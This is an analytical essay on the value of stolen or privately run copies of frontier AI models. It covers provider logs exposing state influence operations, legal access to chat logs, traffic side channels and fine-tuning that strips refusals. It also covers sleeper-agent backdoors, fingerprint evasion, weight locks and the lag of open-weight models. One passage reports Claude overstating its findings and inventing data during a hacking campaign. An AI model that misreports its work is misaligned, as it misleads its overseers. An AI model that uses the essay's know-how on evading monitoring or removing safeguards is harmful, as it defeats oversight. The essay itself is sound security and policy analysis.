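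The user had been submitting such reports for a while, and they covered much more than one campaign. They described 300 operators in the user's province, equivalent teams in others, and more than 100 tactics for silencing critics. Some of these tactics involved forged American court documents and officers posing as US immigration officials. One report listed over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of the posts had received over 300 shares or comments. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations, told reporters that the activity "revealed a lot about China's strategy", according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026).

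Some of these operations took place years before users described them to ChatGPT. In one prompt, a user described how operators had spread a false story that the dissident Jie Lijian had died, using a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone. OpenAI found that the Chinese service of Voice of America had reported such a rumour in 2023. A provider can therefore learn from its logs about work that an office did without any AI, if the office asks a model to tidy up a summary of it.

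In June 2026 OpenAI described a group of accounts that posted comments blaming American data centres for high electricity prices. The accounts probably belonged to a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments, according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). The users had uploaded a report that set out their aims and how they planned to keep their fake accounts from being detected.

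In October OpenAI exposed a Russian operation that ran a front research institute in Latin America, staffed by local people who did not know who they were working for. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with it, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Those reports mentioned the institute by name, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. OpenAI rated the operation's impact five on a six-point scale, the highest rating it had given.

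A service could avoid this sort of exposure by running a modest model on its own computers, because correcting a report's prose does not take a frontier model. The Chinese user's reports claimed that teams in the province had experimented with locally run versions of DeepSeek and Qwen, two families of Chinese open-weight models. Yet somebody in that office still preferred ChatGPT for the reports. OpenAI described an earlier batch of Chinese government-linked accounts as the work of individuals rather than institutions, and a single employee taking a shortcut would explain this case too.

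### Late detection and blind spots

Detection tends to come after the damage has begun. Anthropic did not say when GTG-1002 started, so outsiders can't calculate the delay, but the group had time to launch its campaign before Anthropic noticed its sustained activity. Its operators had told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms running defensive tests, and each task looked reasonable alone. By the time Anthropic published its findings on the Russian group, the hackers had already extracted hundreds of gigabytes of data. An Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 had placed nearly 100 articles under seven invented bylines since July 2025.

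Providers also see only the part of an operation that passes through their models. OpenAI could not tell whether the fake consultancy ever sent its emails, and it could not identify the institution behind a second Chinese influence network in its June report. When it banned Korean-language accounts that behaved like North Korean hackers, it declined to attribute them to North Korea. GTG-1002's orchestration software ran outside Claude, so Anthropic had to infer its design from the requests it received.

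The text in a log can also be false. The Russian operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents in Latin America for which they could claim credit, whether or not they had been involved, and OpenAI could not corroborate all of their claims. In the GTG-1002 case, Claude itself overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, such as passwords that did not work. An analyst who believed either log would overestimate the operation.

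Logs can also mislead when access is stolen. Anthropic's September report describes attackers who used API keys stolen from its customers, so their requests appeared under the customers' names. In such a case, the provider still has the full text of the requests but initially attributes them to the wrong user.

Published figures reveal little about how much misuse providers miss, because they cover only the cases that were caught. OpenAI counted over 40 networks that it had disrupted and reported between February 2024 and October 2025. GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) reported that June that OpenAI had disrupted ten of these operations within three months, and that four of the ten probably came from China. A review by Anthropic covered 832 accounts. Commenting on that review, the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that more sophisticated attackers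 may deliberately use open models or other providers to avoid monitoring. The public cases therefore probably overrepresent careless users, and although they show what logs can reveal about a user, they cannot show how often careful attackers go undetected.

### Courts, police and intelligence agencies

A provider's logs can reach readers the user never considered, partly because providers voluntarily share some of what the logs show. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they shared findings from these cases with the authorities, and both publish reports that anyone can read, including the suspects' rivals.

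Governments can also compel disclosure. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 lets investigators get the contents of stored messages with a warrant, and basic account records, such as names and payment details, with a subpoena. A judge can forbid the provider from telling the customer. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American providers to produce data they control even if it is stored abroad, so a promise to keep a European customer's data in Europe protects it less than the customer might hope. Police can also use known prompts to identify a person. Forbes reported in October 2025 that investigators who already knew some of a suspect's prompts had obtained a warrant ordering OpenAI to identify the account.

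For a foreign government, the more important power is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets American intelligence agencies compel American companies to help collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States. A special court approves the rules and the general categories of intelligence once a year but does not review individual targets, of whom there were about 290,000 in 2024. An AI provider that handles users' messages probably falls within the law's definition of a service provider, which Congress widened in 2024. The government's directives are secret, so a foreign customer cannot find out whether its provider has received one.

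The 2024 renewal of Section 702, the US surveillance law, ran only to April 2026. An expiry date protects foreign users less than it seems to, because collection can continue for up to a year after a lapse under certifications the court has already approved. A government deciding whether to trust an American provider would also have to consider that a later Congress could restore the law.

Private lawsuits can also force a provider to keep logs longer. In May 2025 a judge hearing the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had erased. The order did not cover business customers with zero data retention, whose conversations OpenAI had never stored. OpenAI's obligation to save new chats ended that September. Later in the case the court ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20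 million chats, stripped of identifying details, from people who had no part in the dispute.

Users of Chinese services face a similar problem. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Some scholars read this as a general duty that lets the security services demand almost anything. Others point out that the law limits cooperation to what other laws allow, and that Chinese agencies already had wide powers over companies before it passed. This disagreement matters little to foreign customers, who would probably never learn of a demand and have no independent court in China where they could challenge one.

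DeepSeek, whose chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025, said in its privacy policy that it stored users' data on servers in China. Within weeks, Taiwan and Australia had barred it from government devices, and several South Korean ministries had blocked access to it. Officials there worried that their staff would paste internal documents into a service that a foreign government can access, as the Chinese police employee did with ChatGPT. A government doesn't need proof that a foreign government reads the logs to justify a ban, because a ban does little harm and the secrets in an internal document may be very valuable.

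### Using a provider without being seen

Zero data retention is the simplest protection. It works well against later demands for old conversations, as the New York Times case showed, because the provider has no copies to hand over. But the provider's computers still handle the text in readable form while they produce the answer, and Anthropic still runs its real-time classifiers on zero-retention traffic and enforces its usage policy. The provider also knows who the customer is and how much it uses the model. The customer cannot check that the provider keeps its promise not to retain data, and an order to start recording could override that promise.

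Confidential computing tries to use hardware to stop a provider from reading customers' data, instead of relying on its promise not to. The processor keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts them only inside a protected area that the machine's operator should be unable to read. Before sending anything, the customer's software uses a step called remote attestation to get a signed statement from the chip identifying the program running there. If it is not the expected program, the software stops. Apple has built a version of confidential computing for AI requests from its devices, and Nvidia's data-centre chips have supported it since the H100.

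The customer then has to trust the chip maker and the program inside, which may run classifiers and report what they flag. The protected area is also vulnerable to someone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from protected areas on Intel and AMD processors with less than $1,000 of equipment attached to the memory. The need for physical access rules out most hackers, but not the company that owns the data centre or a government that can order it to cooperate.

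Even if everything inside the data centre were kept secret, the connection to it could still leak information. *Whisper Leak*, a study published in November 2025 by the Microsoft researchers Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or, examines what an observer can learn from encrypted chatbot traffic. Most chatbots send their answer piece by piece as the model writes it. Encryption hides the words but not the size of each data packet or the time between packets, both of which vary with the content.

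The researchers sent chatbots 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, mixed with thousands of unrelated questions, and trained software to tell the two apart using only the size and timing of the traffic. Across 28 models, the software often scored above 98 percent on a standard measure of accuracy. They then estimated how it would perform on a network where only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic. For many models, every conversation it flagged would have been about the topic, but it would have missed most of the relevant conversations.

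An internet provider, or a state that controls one, could use this to identify people who ask about a forbidden subject. It would have to choose the subject in advance and train the attack on traffic from the same chatbot. The study tested only one topic. OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI responded by adding random padding to their traffic, which weakens the attack. An observer can still see when a ministry connects to an AI company and how much data they exchange.

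*Private Information Retrieval* (1995), by the cryptographers Benny Chor, Oded Goldreich, Eyal Kushilevitz and Madhu Sudan, formalized the underlying problem of how someone could look up an entry in a database without the database's owner learning which entry it was. For instance, an investor who keeps asking for the price of one stock reveals an interest in that stock, even if the price is public.

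Suppose the database is a string of $n$ bits, $x_1$ to $x_n$, and the user wants $x_i$. Two servers hold identical copies and do not communicate. The user picks a random set $S$ of positions and sends it to the first server. The user sends the second server the same set, but with position $i$ added if it was missing or removed if it was there. Each server adds up the bits at the positions in its set and returns 1 if the total is odd or 0 if it is even. The two sets differ only in position $i$, so the answers are the same if $x_i$ is 0 and differ if it is 1. Each server receives only a random set, which contains no information about $i$.

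The method fails if the servers share the requests they receive, because the two sets differ only in the entry the user wanted. The servers also have to process about half of the database to retrieve one bit, and the requests are as long as the database, although the paper gives schemes that need far less communication. Later researchers found single-server methods whose privacy relies on mathematical problems being hard to solve.

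None of this carries over easily to a language model. A prompt does not point to an entry in a fixed list, so the provider would have to run the whole model on an encrypted prompt without decrypting it. Methods for doing this exist, but they are far too slow for a frontier model.

The 1995 paper also proved that with a single server and perfect secrecy, no method needs less communication than downloading the entire database. Downloading everything keeps the user's choice secret because the owner can't tell which entry the user then reads. The proof concerns databases and does not extend to AI models, but running a private copy of the weights hides a user's questions in much the same way.

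## What does a secret copy give its holder, and what does it lack?

A secret copy hides its holder's questions because it runs entirely on the holder's own machines, and most of its other advantages have the same cause. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for limiting access to the most capable systems, lists what a developer can do while it hosts a model: monitor usage, limit its rate, detect unusual activity, investigate abuse, revoke access, update the safeguards and discontinue the model. The developer can do none of these things with a copy that someone else has downloaded. The proposal is about open-weight models, but the same is true of a stolen copy.

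### What the holder gains

The holder of a copy decides whether to log its use. Prompts, files and answers stay on the holder's machines, so no provider can read them or hand them to a court. An intelligence service will probably still want a record of what its officers asked. A rival who broke into its network could read that record, but the service already runs that risk with its other files.

Nobody can ban the holder, because a private copy runs without an account key. The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in one evening would have had no effect on a copy of their weights in another country.

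Patches don't reach the copy, so any trick that gets past the refusals trained into its weights keeps working indefinitely. The holder can also take their time looking for such tricks, because failed attempts don't get an account flagged.

A copy also never changes unless its holder changes it, whereas providers retire hosted models quickly. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) examined 8,931 mentions of AI models in biomedical papers and found that in 41.6 percent of them, the model had a confirmed retirement date within two years of the paper's publication. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lasted 16 months, and OpenAI scheduled the base version of GPT-5 for retirement after 16 months. When a hosted model is retired, anyone who built a tool around it must test the tool again on a successor, which may refuse requests that the old model answered. The holder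 of a copy can keep using the same tool for years.

The holder of a stolen copy can use it on secret data without sending that data to the provider. An API customer who wants an AI model to search an archive of intercepted messages has to send the provider those messages, which few intelligence services would accept. The holder of a copy can run the model and search the archive on a network with no outside connection.

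Further training can remove the model's refusals, because training a model to refuse changes its behaviour much more than its knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research which found that fine-tuning typically adds only a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites research in which fewer than 100 training examples reversed the safeguards of open-weight models.

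Many providers sell fine-tuning as a service, but they can screen the training examples, test the altered model and delete it, and log whatever the customer does with it. They can do none of this with a private copy. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that a customer can do much the same without holding any weights. In research from 2024, as few as ten hostile examples, costing less than $0.20, compromised a model's safety training through OpenAI's own API, which is a good argument against treating hosted models as safe by nature.

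O'Brien and colleagues studied a safeguard that would remain in stolen weights. They filtered dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learned it and fine-tuning had much less to restore. The method suits knowledge that a developer wants no customer to have. It doesn't help much with Mythos 5, because Anthropic offers that model to defenders for its skill at breaking into software. Fable 5 has the same weights, so a thief who took either model would get that skill.

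Finally, the holder can inspect the model completely, including every intermediate number in its calculations. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model partly by whether the user can get the full list of probabilities the model calculates for any input. A customer of a hosted model usually sees only the chosen words.

A secret copy is most useful to an attacker while other people still rely on the same model. Suppose a company's email assistant runs on the hosted version. An attacker could use the copy to find messages that mislead the model, and the provider would see none of the failed attempts, only the final attack. Some of these messages would fail against the hosted version, which has filters and hidden instructions that the copy lacks. The advantage also ends when the provider retires that version, so it is greatest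 soon after the theft.

Inspecting the weights reveals less about how to build the next model. In the short blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee argues that the weights show the model's architecture but little else about how the developer trained it. He makes an exception for a model trained on the developer's internal documents, because a thief could question it about the company's research.

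### Why nobody can take a copy back

A thief can return stolen weights and still keep as many copies as they have storage for. At one gigabyte per second, a one-terabyte file takes about 17 minutes to copy. An intelligence service might spend millions of dollars getting the first copy, but later copies cost only the storage.

Nobody can verify that a thief has deleted the weights. The owner might watch the thief erase a disk and confirm that it held the model, but would still have to search every other place where a copy might be, including places the thief never mentioned. A court order, a ransom payment or an agreement between two governments to secure deletion would therefore depend on the thief's honesty.

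The developer may also not know that its weights were copied, because copying leaves the original unchanged. The only traces are in the developer's own system records. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checks on a model's answers that would raise the time needed to copy the weights covertly from minutes or hours to days or years. If copying took only a few days, a developer who reviewed its records weekly might not learn of the theft until it was over.

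Learning of the theft still helps the owner a little. The owner can warn the makers of software the model is good at attacking, fix the vulnerability the thief used, and tell its government what a rival now has. But once the thief has the copy, the owner can't stop its use. The copy stays secret only until somebody talks, publishes something or gets caught.

### What happened to LLaMA

Meta lost control of its language model LLaMA within days of announcing it on 24 February 2023. The company offered the weights to approved researchers, case by case, but on 3 March somebody posted them as a torrent on the message board 4chan. People who download a torrent pass pieces of the file to one another, so no central server holds it. According to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the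 public. Meta did not deny the leak and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers.

On 6 March Meta sent takedown requests to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and Hugging Face complied. Two weeks later Meta filed a copyright complaint about a program on the code-sharing site GitHub that downloaded the weights, and GitHub removed the program the next day. Meta could get web pages taken down this way, but it could not remove copies people had already downloaded.

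In June 2023, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive that LLaMA was available to anyone "without monitoring or oversight". Their letter, which Hawley's office published in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), also mentions Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford University had built from LLaMA. Stanford took Alpaca offline soon after its release because it gave false and troubling answers. Stanford could do this because it ran the chatbot itself, but the LLaMA weights stayed in circulation.

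On 18 July Meta released the successor, Llama 2, with weights anyone could download (*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, 2025). The leak may have made that decision easier, but it was probably not the only reason. According to the senators, Meta's chief AI scientist had said that open models were key to the company's commercial success.

The Meta case is strong evidence that weights cannot be recalled once copies spread. Meta had money and good lawyers, it acted within days, and the websites cooperated, yet copies survived. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise says that removing an open-weight model from the main websites significantly hinders casual users, but that motivated users can still find a copy elsewhere.

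The LLaMA leak is poor evidence about secret theft, though, because whoever leaked the model wanted everyone to have it. The leak is also poor evidence about removing refusals, because LLaMA had few to remove. According to the senators, for example, LLaMA wrote a message from a fake son who needed money when asked, while ChatGPT refused.

### What the holder lacks

A stolen copy stays as it was on the day of the theft and loses value as newer models appear, while a customer with an account can use the provider's next model when it comes out. The holder can train the copy further, but *Project Greenhouse* (2026), which argues for fully open models, points out that an organisation with only the weights cannot rebuild the model with a different mix of data or a different architecture. That would require the original data and training recipe. If the developer's releases stop, the organisation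 may reach a "dead end". A thief is in that position from the start, unless they also stole the recipe.

The holder also lacks the provider's tools and engineers. Hosted models come with web search, a safe place to run code and software that coordinates several agents, and the thief has to build or find substitutes. Some of the provider's safeguards would also be useful to the thief. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which describes two models whose weights OpenAI published, warns that some developers will need extra safeguards to match those built into its hosted products. A thief would not want the filters that block harmful requests, but might want the ones that stop an outsider from hijacking the model through a malicious web page. The holder must also pay for the chips, electricity and staff to run the copy.

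The thief also can't be sure that the copy is sound. People who publish open weights often publish a checksum, a short code calculated from the file that lets a downloader confirm that nothing has changed. A thief has nothing trustworthy to compare the file with. The file may be damaged, it may be an unfinished version from the middle of training, or the developer may have left it as bait. A badly damaged model produces obvious nonsense, but a slightly damaged one is wrong only a little more often, which is harder to notice. The thief could put the same questions to the hosted model and compare the answers, but that requires an account and creates the logs that the copy was supposed to avoid.

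The weights may also contain hidden behaviour. Developers can train a model to respond in a fixed way to a secret input and otherwise behave normally. Someone who holds the weights can look at every number and still not know which input to try, because the hidden behaviour is spread over a vast number of weights that also produce ordinary behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers trained models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted flaws when it gave 2024. An intelligence service would have to consider that a developer or its government might have trained the model to do something similar, such as insert flaws into code whenever a certain kind of target comes up. No public evidence shows that any developer has done this to a model it offers to customers, but the holder would still have to check the model's most important work by other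 means.

The copy also becomes harder to keep secret as more people use it. If the weights leak onward, the owner can examine them. Banerjee expects that a state would avoid publishing a stolen model because it would suffer diplomatically if the world learned of the theft. Publishing the model's answers could also expose the theft. Some developers can build a faint statistical pattern into a model's choice of words, and an owner who collected enough text from a propaganda campaign might find it.

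### How an owner could recognise a copy

Most methods for recognising a copy use pairs of secret questions and answers, which researchers call fingerprints. The owner sends a secret question to a suspicious service and checks whether the reply matches. Some fingerprints use the model's existing oddities, such as a meaningless string of characters that happens to make it produce a particular number. For others, the owner trains the model to give an unlikely answer to a chosen question.

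One match might be a coincidence, so the owner uses several secret questions. For example, if an unrelated model had a one in 1,000 chance of giving the expected answer to each question, and the questions were independent, it would match on all three of three questions once in a billion tests. A dishonest claimant could also plant a fingerprint in somebody else's model and call it evidence of ownership. A scheme called Chain & Hash prevents this by tying the questions and answers together cryptographically, which makes forging a conflicting set computationally infeasible, according to *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026).

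Questions of this kind have exposed at least one copied model. In 2024 the makers of Llama3-V released it without disclosing that they had derived it from another team's open model. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) describes how outsiders compared the two models' responses and public pressure led to Llama3-V's withdrawal.

Watermarks can also help trace a leak. If a developer gives each customer a differently marked copy, it can tell from a leaked file which customer's copy it was. Mistral had a model leak in January 2024. *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, in The Decoder, reports a statement by Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had posted a watermarked copy. The press reports do not explain whether Mistral used the watermark to identify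 the customer.

Fingerprinting methods are much less reliable against a host who expects the test. Nasery and colleagues assumed that the host had the weights and knew how the fingerprinting scheme worked, but not the secret questions. Their simulated host evaded every check under eight of ten published schemes, and 94 and 65 percent of checks under the other two. The model remained useful to ordinary customers throughout. A year later, *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) introduced a scheme that spreads the owner's signature over a pattern of answers instead of relying on a few secret question-and-answer pairs. It is designed mainly to survive common changes to the model, which is easier than catching a host who is actively trying to hide.

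Private use defeats these tests without any such effort, because a copy on a closed network answers only its holder and the owner cannot send it the secret question. The fingerprint is still in the weights, but it becomes useful only if the holder lets outsiders use the copy or somebody brings the file out. With the file, the owner could examine the weights directly. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes methods for inferring which base model a variant descends from, and watermarks designed to survive modification of the weights. Recognition can therefore deter a thief from publishing the model or selling access to it, but it does little against an intelligence service that keeps the copy to itself.

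### Weights that need a key

A watermark can identify a leaked model but leaves it fully usable, a weakness that *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) criticises. Several groups have therefore proposed locks that would make the weights useless without something the owner controls.

The simplest way to lock a model's weights is to encrypt them. With *CryptoTensors* (2025), a file format for distributing models, the developer encrypts each table of weights with a separate key. The user's software requests the keys from a remote server, which releases them only if the request meets the terms of the licence. A developer could make the licence expire by setting the server to stop releasing keys. *SECNEURON* (2025) extends the idea to parts of a model, so a developer could switch a single ability on or off by exchanging keys with the user's device.

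Encrypting the weights and keeping the key on a server works against someone who has only the encrypted file. But the user's machine has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Unless special hardware protects them at that point, someone who controls the machine can copy the decrypted weights and no longer needs the key server.

Other designs therefore tie the key to one piece of hardware. *Tessera* (2026), a design for phones and similar devices, gives each chip a private key that the manufacturer fuses into the silicon. The developer encrypts the weights with a random key, encrypts that key so that only this chip can unlock it, and sends both to the user, so the file is useless on any other device. A protected part of the chip checks which application requested the key and passes the key directly to the decryption hardware, so that neither the operating system nor the user sees it.

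A lock can also be part of the model. *LLA* (2025) shuffles some of the numbers inside the calculation so that only an accelerator chip with the right key can put them back in order. *Authority Backdoor* (2025) trains a model to work well only when each input carries a signal from a particular device. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* withholds a small set of especially important weights and uses them as the key.

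Most of these schemes have passed tests against particular attacks, which is weaker than a proof that no attack can work. *LoREnc* (2026), another encryption scheme for models on users' devices, claims only practical resistance and does not analyse physical attacks or leaked keys, both of which an intelligence service would try to exploit. The field is also young and scattered. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) presented licences that bind weights to one device as a new idea in August 2026, four months after *Tessera* described a way to do it.

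The company Taalas takes the most radical approach, building a model's weights permanently into the transistors of a chip that can run nothing else. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) puts the chip's speed at about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, roughly ten times that of an ordinary AI chip. Customers have no file to copy, but whoever designs the chip needs the weights in readable form, so a thief could look for them there.

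The same problem affects every lock, because a lock protects only the copies that a developer hands out in locked form. A thief inside the developer's network would look for the weights where they are still readable. One such place is training, where the weights change continually and researchers work with many intermediate versions. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Security Priorities*, an agenda by researchers at RAND, the security company Irregular and other organisations, that current work on protected hardware focuses mostly on running finished models, although training involves equally sensitive material.

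The owner cannot add a lock to weights that a thief already has unencrypted. An expiry date works only if the software or the chip checks it, and the thief chooses both. The model's calculations are ordinary multiplication and addition, which give the same result on any suitable chip and on any date.

The best hope of closing this gap is to keep the readable weights inside protected hardware at all times, even at the developer's own site. Gekker and colleagues propose a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that stores the weights and does all the computing inside. It would have no operating system and would output little more than the model's answers, so a thief who got into the surrounding network would find no weights file to steal. The module is probably several years from practical use. Leading firms estimate that making hardware resist tampering by the most capable states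 will take between 18 months and four years, and the module also needs an AI chip that can only run models and never reveal them.

Even a perfect module would have to give answers to be useful, and Gekker and colleagues consider distillation from those answers an unsolved problem. A model distilled this way might be worse than the original, but its holder could run it privately, and the developer could not recall it.

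## Can lasting, unlogged use be had without stealing a model?

Anyone can use a capable model privately, for as long as they like, by downloading open weights. A company with enough chips and engineers can also train its own model on a frontier model's answers. How much an attacker gains by stealing a model instead depends mostly on how far the models from these two routes lag behind the frontier, and for how long.

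### How far behind are open-weight models?

The research group Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better than the highest-scoring open-weight model available that day. On average, that date was four months earlier. In an earlier analysis covering January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch found a gap of three months.

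"Not significantly better" is a lenient test. Each score depends partly on which benchmark results went into it, so Epoch recalculated the scores many times from randomly resampled results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older frontier model if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open-weight model's main score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

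The true lag may be even longer. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Private tests may exaggerate the gap, though, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through third-party hosts, which may serve a degraded version. Epoch also notes that leading companies do not always release their most capable models, and its index can't score a model that nobody outside the company has tested.

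Newer figures are similar. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 93 days behind on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. In September, open-weight models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

### The gap in hacking ability

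Attackers care more about some abilities than others, and general scores can hide a larger gap between open and closed models in hacking. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek, with older closed models. AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, ranging from work a data analyst might manage to work that normally takes a security expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

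AISI's longer test used a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack takes 32 steps and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for hacking even when it came out. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it had only a few such networks. The networks also had no defenders.

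Together the two tests gave a lag of four to seven months, down from the six to ten months AISI measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, against a cybersecurity version of Epoch's index and found a lag of six to seven months. The two organisations used different tests, so the higher figure doesn't show that the gap widened again.

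AISI warned that its result could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. In tests by AISI and its American counterpart CAISI, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on offensive tasks, The Decoder reported in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A thief who wanted a model for hacking would therefore have gained much more from stealing a leading US model than the four-month average suggests.

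### How a thief's lead runs out

The head start is how much more capable a frontier model is than the best open-weight model at a given moment, which is different from the lag in months. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index by the firm Artificial Analysis, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5, then the best closed model, scored 60, so anyone who had stolen it would have had a model nine points ahead of the best open-weight one.

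Someone who had stolen Google's Gemini 3 Pro when it came out in November 2025 would have had a model that scores 153.5 on Epoch's index. The table shows how the head start would have shrunk by comparing that score with those of Chinese open-weight models released over the next five months.

| Date | New open-weight model | Its score | Lead of the stolen Gemini 3 Pro | Lead of the best closed model on sale |
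|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 146.5 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 27 January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| 7 April 2026 | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 | 3.5 | 7.8 |
| 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 1.9 | 6.1 |

Frontier companies kept a lead of six to eight points by releasing better models, but the thief's lead would have fallen from 7.0 points to 1.9 in less than five months. Epoch's margin of error on each score is several points, so the thief might have had no lead by the end.

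A thief also loses time at the start. If open-weight models catch up after five months and the thief needs two months to copy the weights and get them running, the advantage lasts three months. Stealing a model before its release gains time instead. Banerjee sees "decent value" in this if the model greatly speeds up AI research, because a country that was behind could use it to catch up.

The lead shrinks only as long as somebody keeps publishing good weights, and companies seem to be growing less willing to do so. Meta published the weights of its Llama models but not those of their successor, Muse Spark. The research firm RedMonk found that companies were taking longer to publish the weights after announcing a model, increasingly for commercial reasons, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases because it lost access to advanced chips, and the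 lag of Chinese models could grow to nine months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. A longer lag would let a stolen model keep its advantage for longer.

### Which uses need the best model?

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study of securing model weights, says that how much value a stolen model loses over time depends on what the thief wants it for. Banerjee considers a thief who wants to sell the weights to another government. He thinks some states might be willing to pay more than $100 million, but doubts the weights are worth much, partly because they add little if free models are only a couple of months behind.

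The two views are compatible because some uses need the best model available, while others need only one that is good enough. An attacker who wants to translate documents or sort an archive has no reason to steal a model if a free one does the job well, even if the best models are far better. RedMonk uses the Claude Opus and ChatGPT models of November 2025 as a rough threshold for "good enough" in practical work, and thinks open-weight models reached it between April and July 2026. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, likewise judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that lifted Anthropic's annual revenue above $65 billion.

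Some hacking falls into this group too. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 per release. Free models are also cheap to run. On AISI's simulated network, a full-length attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. State hackers and criminals already use open-weight models.

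The best model matters when a user is competing with someone who also has a good one. An attacker looking for unknown flaws in widely used software competes with defenders who look for the same flaws to fix them. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for those defenders to prepare, since they can use the best closed models before everyone has something similar. By the time an open-weight model is as good as Mythos Preview, defenders may have fixed much of what Mythos Preview could find. A thief who had the weights today could look for those flaws before defenders fixed them.

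Banerjee's argument is therefore strong for ordinary work but weak for this kind of race. It also assumes that free models lag by a couple of months, while most measurements put the lag between three and seven months, with the longer figures for hacking. If a use needs a fixed level of ability, a stolen copy may be very valuable until the first free model reaches that level, but it adds almost nothing afterward.

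### How answers become training data

The other way to get a private model is distillation, which means training a "student" model to imitate a "teacher". Helen Toner (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Google researchers first developed the method in 2015 for images and speech.

In the original form, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible answer. For a blurry photograph, a teacher might give 70 percent to "cat", 25 percent to "lynx" and 5 percent to "dog". Training adjusts the student's probabilities $q_i$ to minimize $-\sum_i p_i \log q_i$, where $p_i$ are the teacher's probabilities. The sum is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are the same, so the student learns that the picture shows a cat and that cats look more like lynxes than like dogs.

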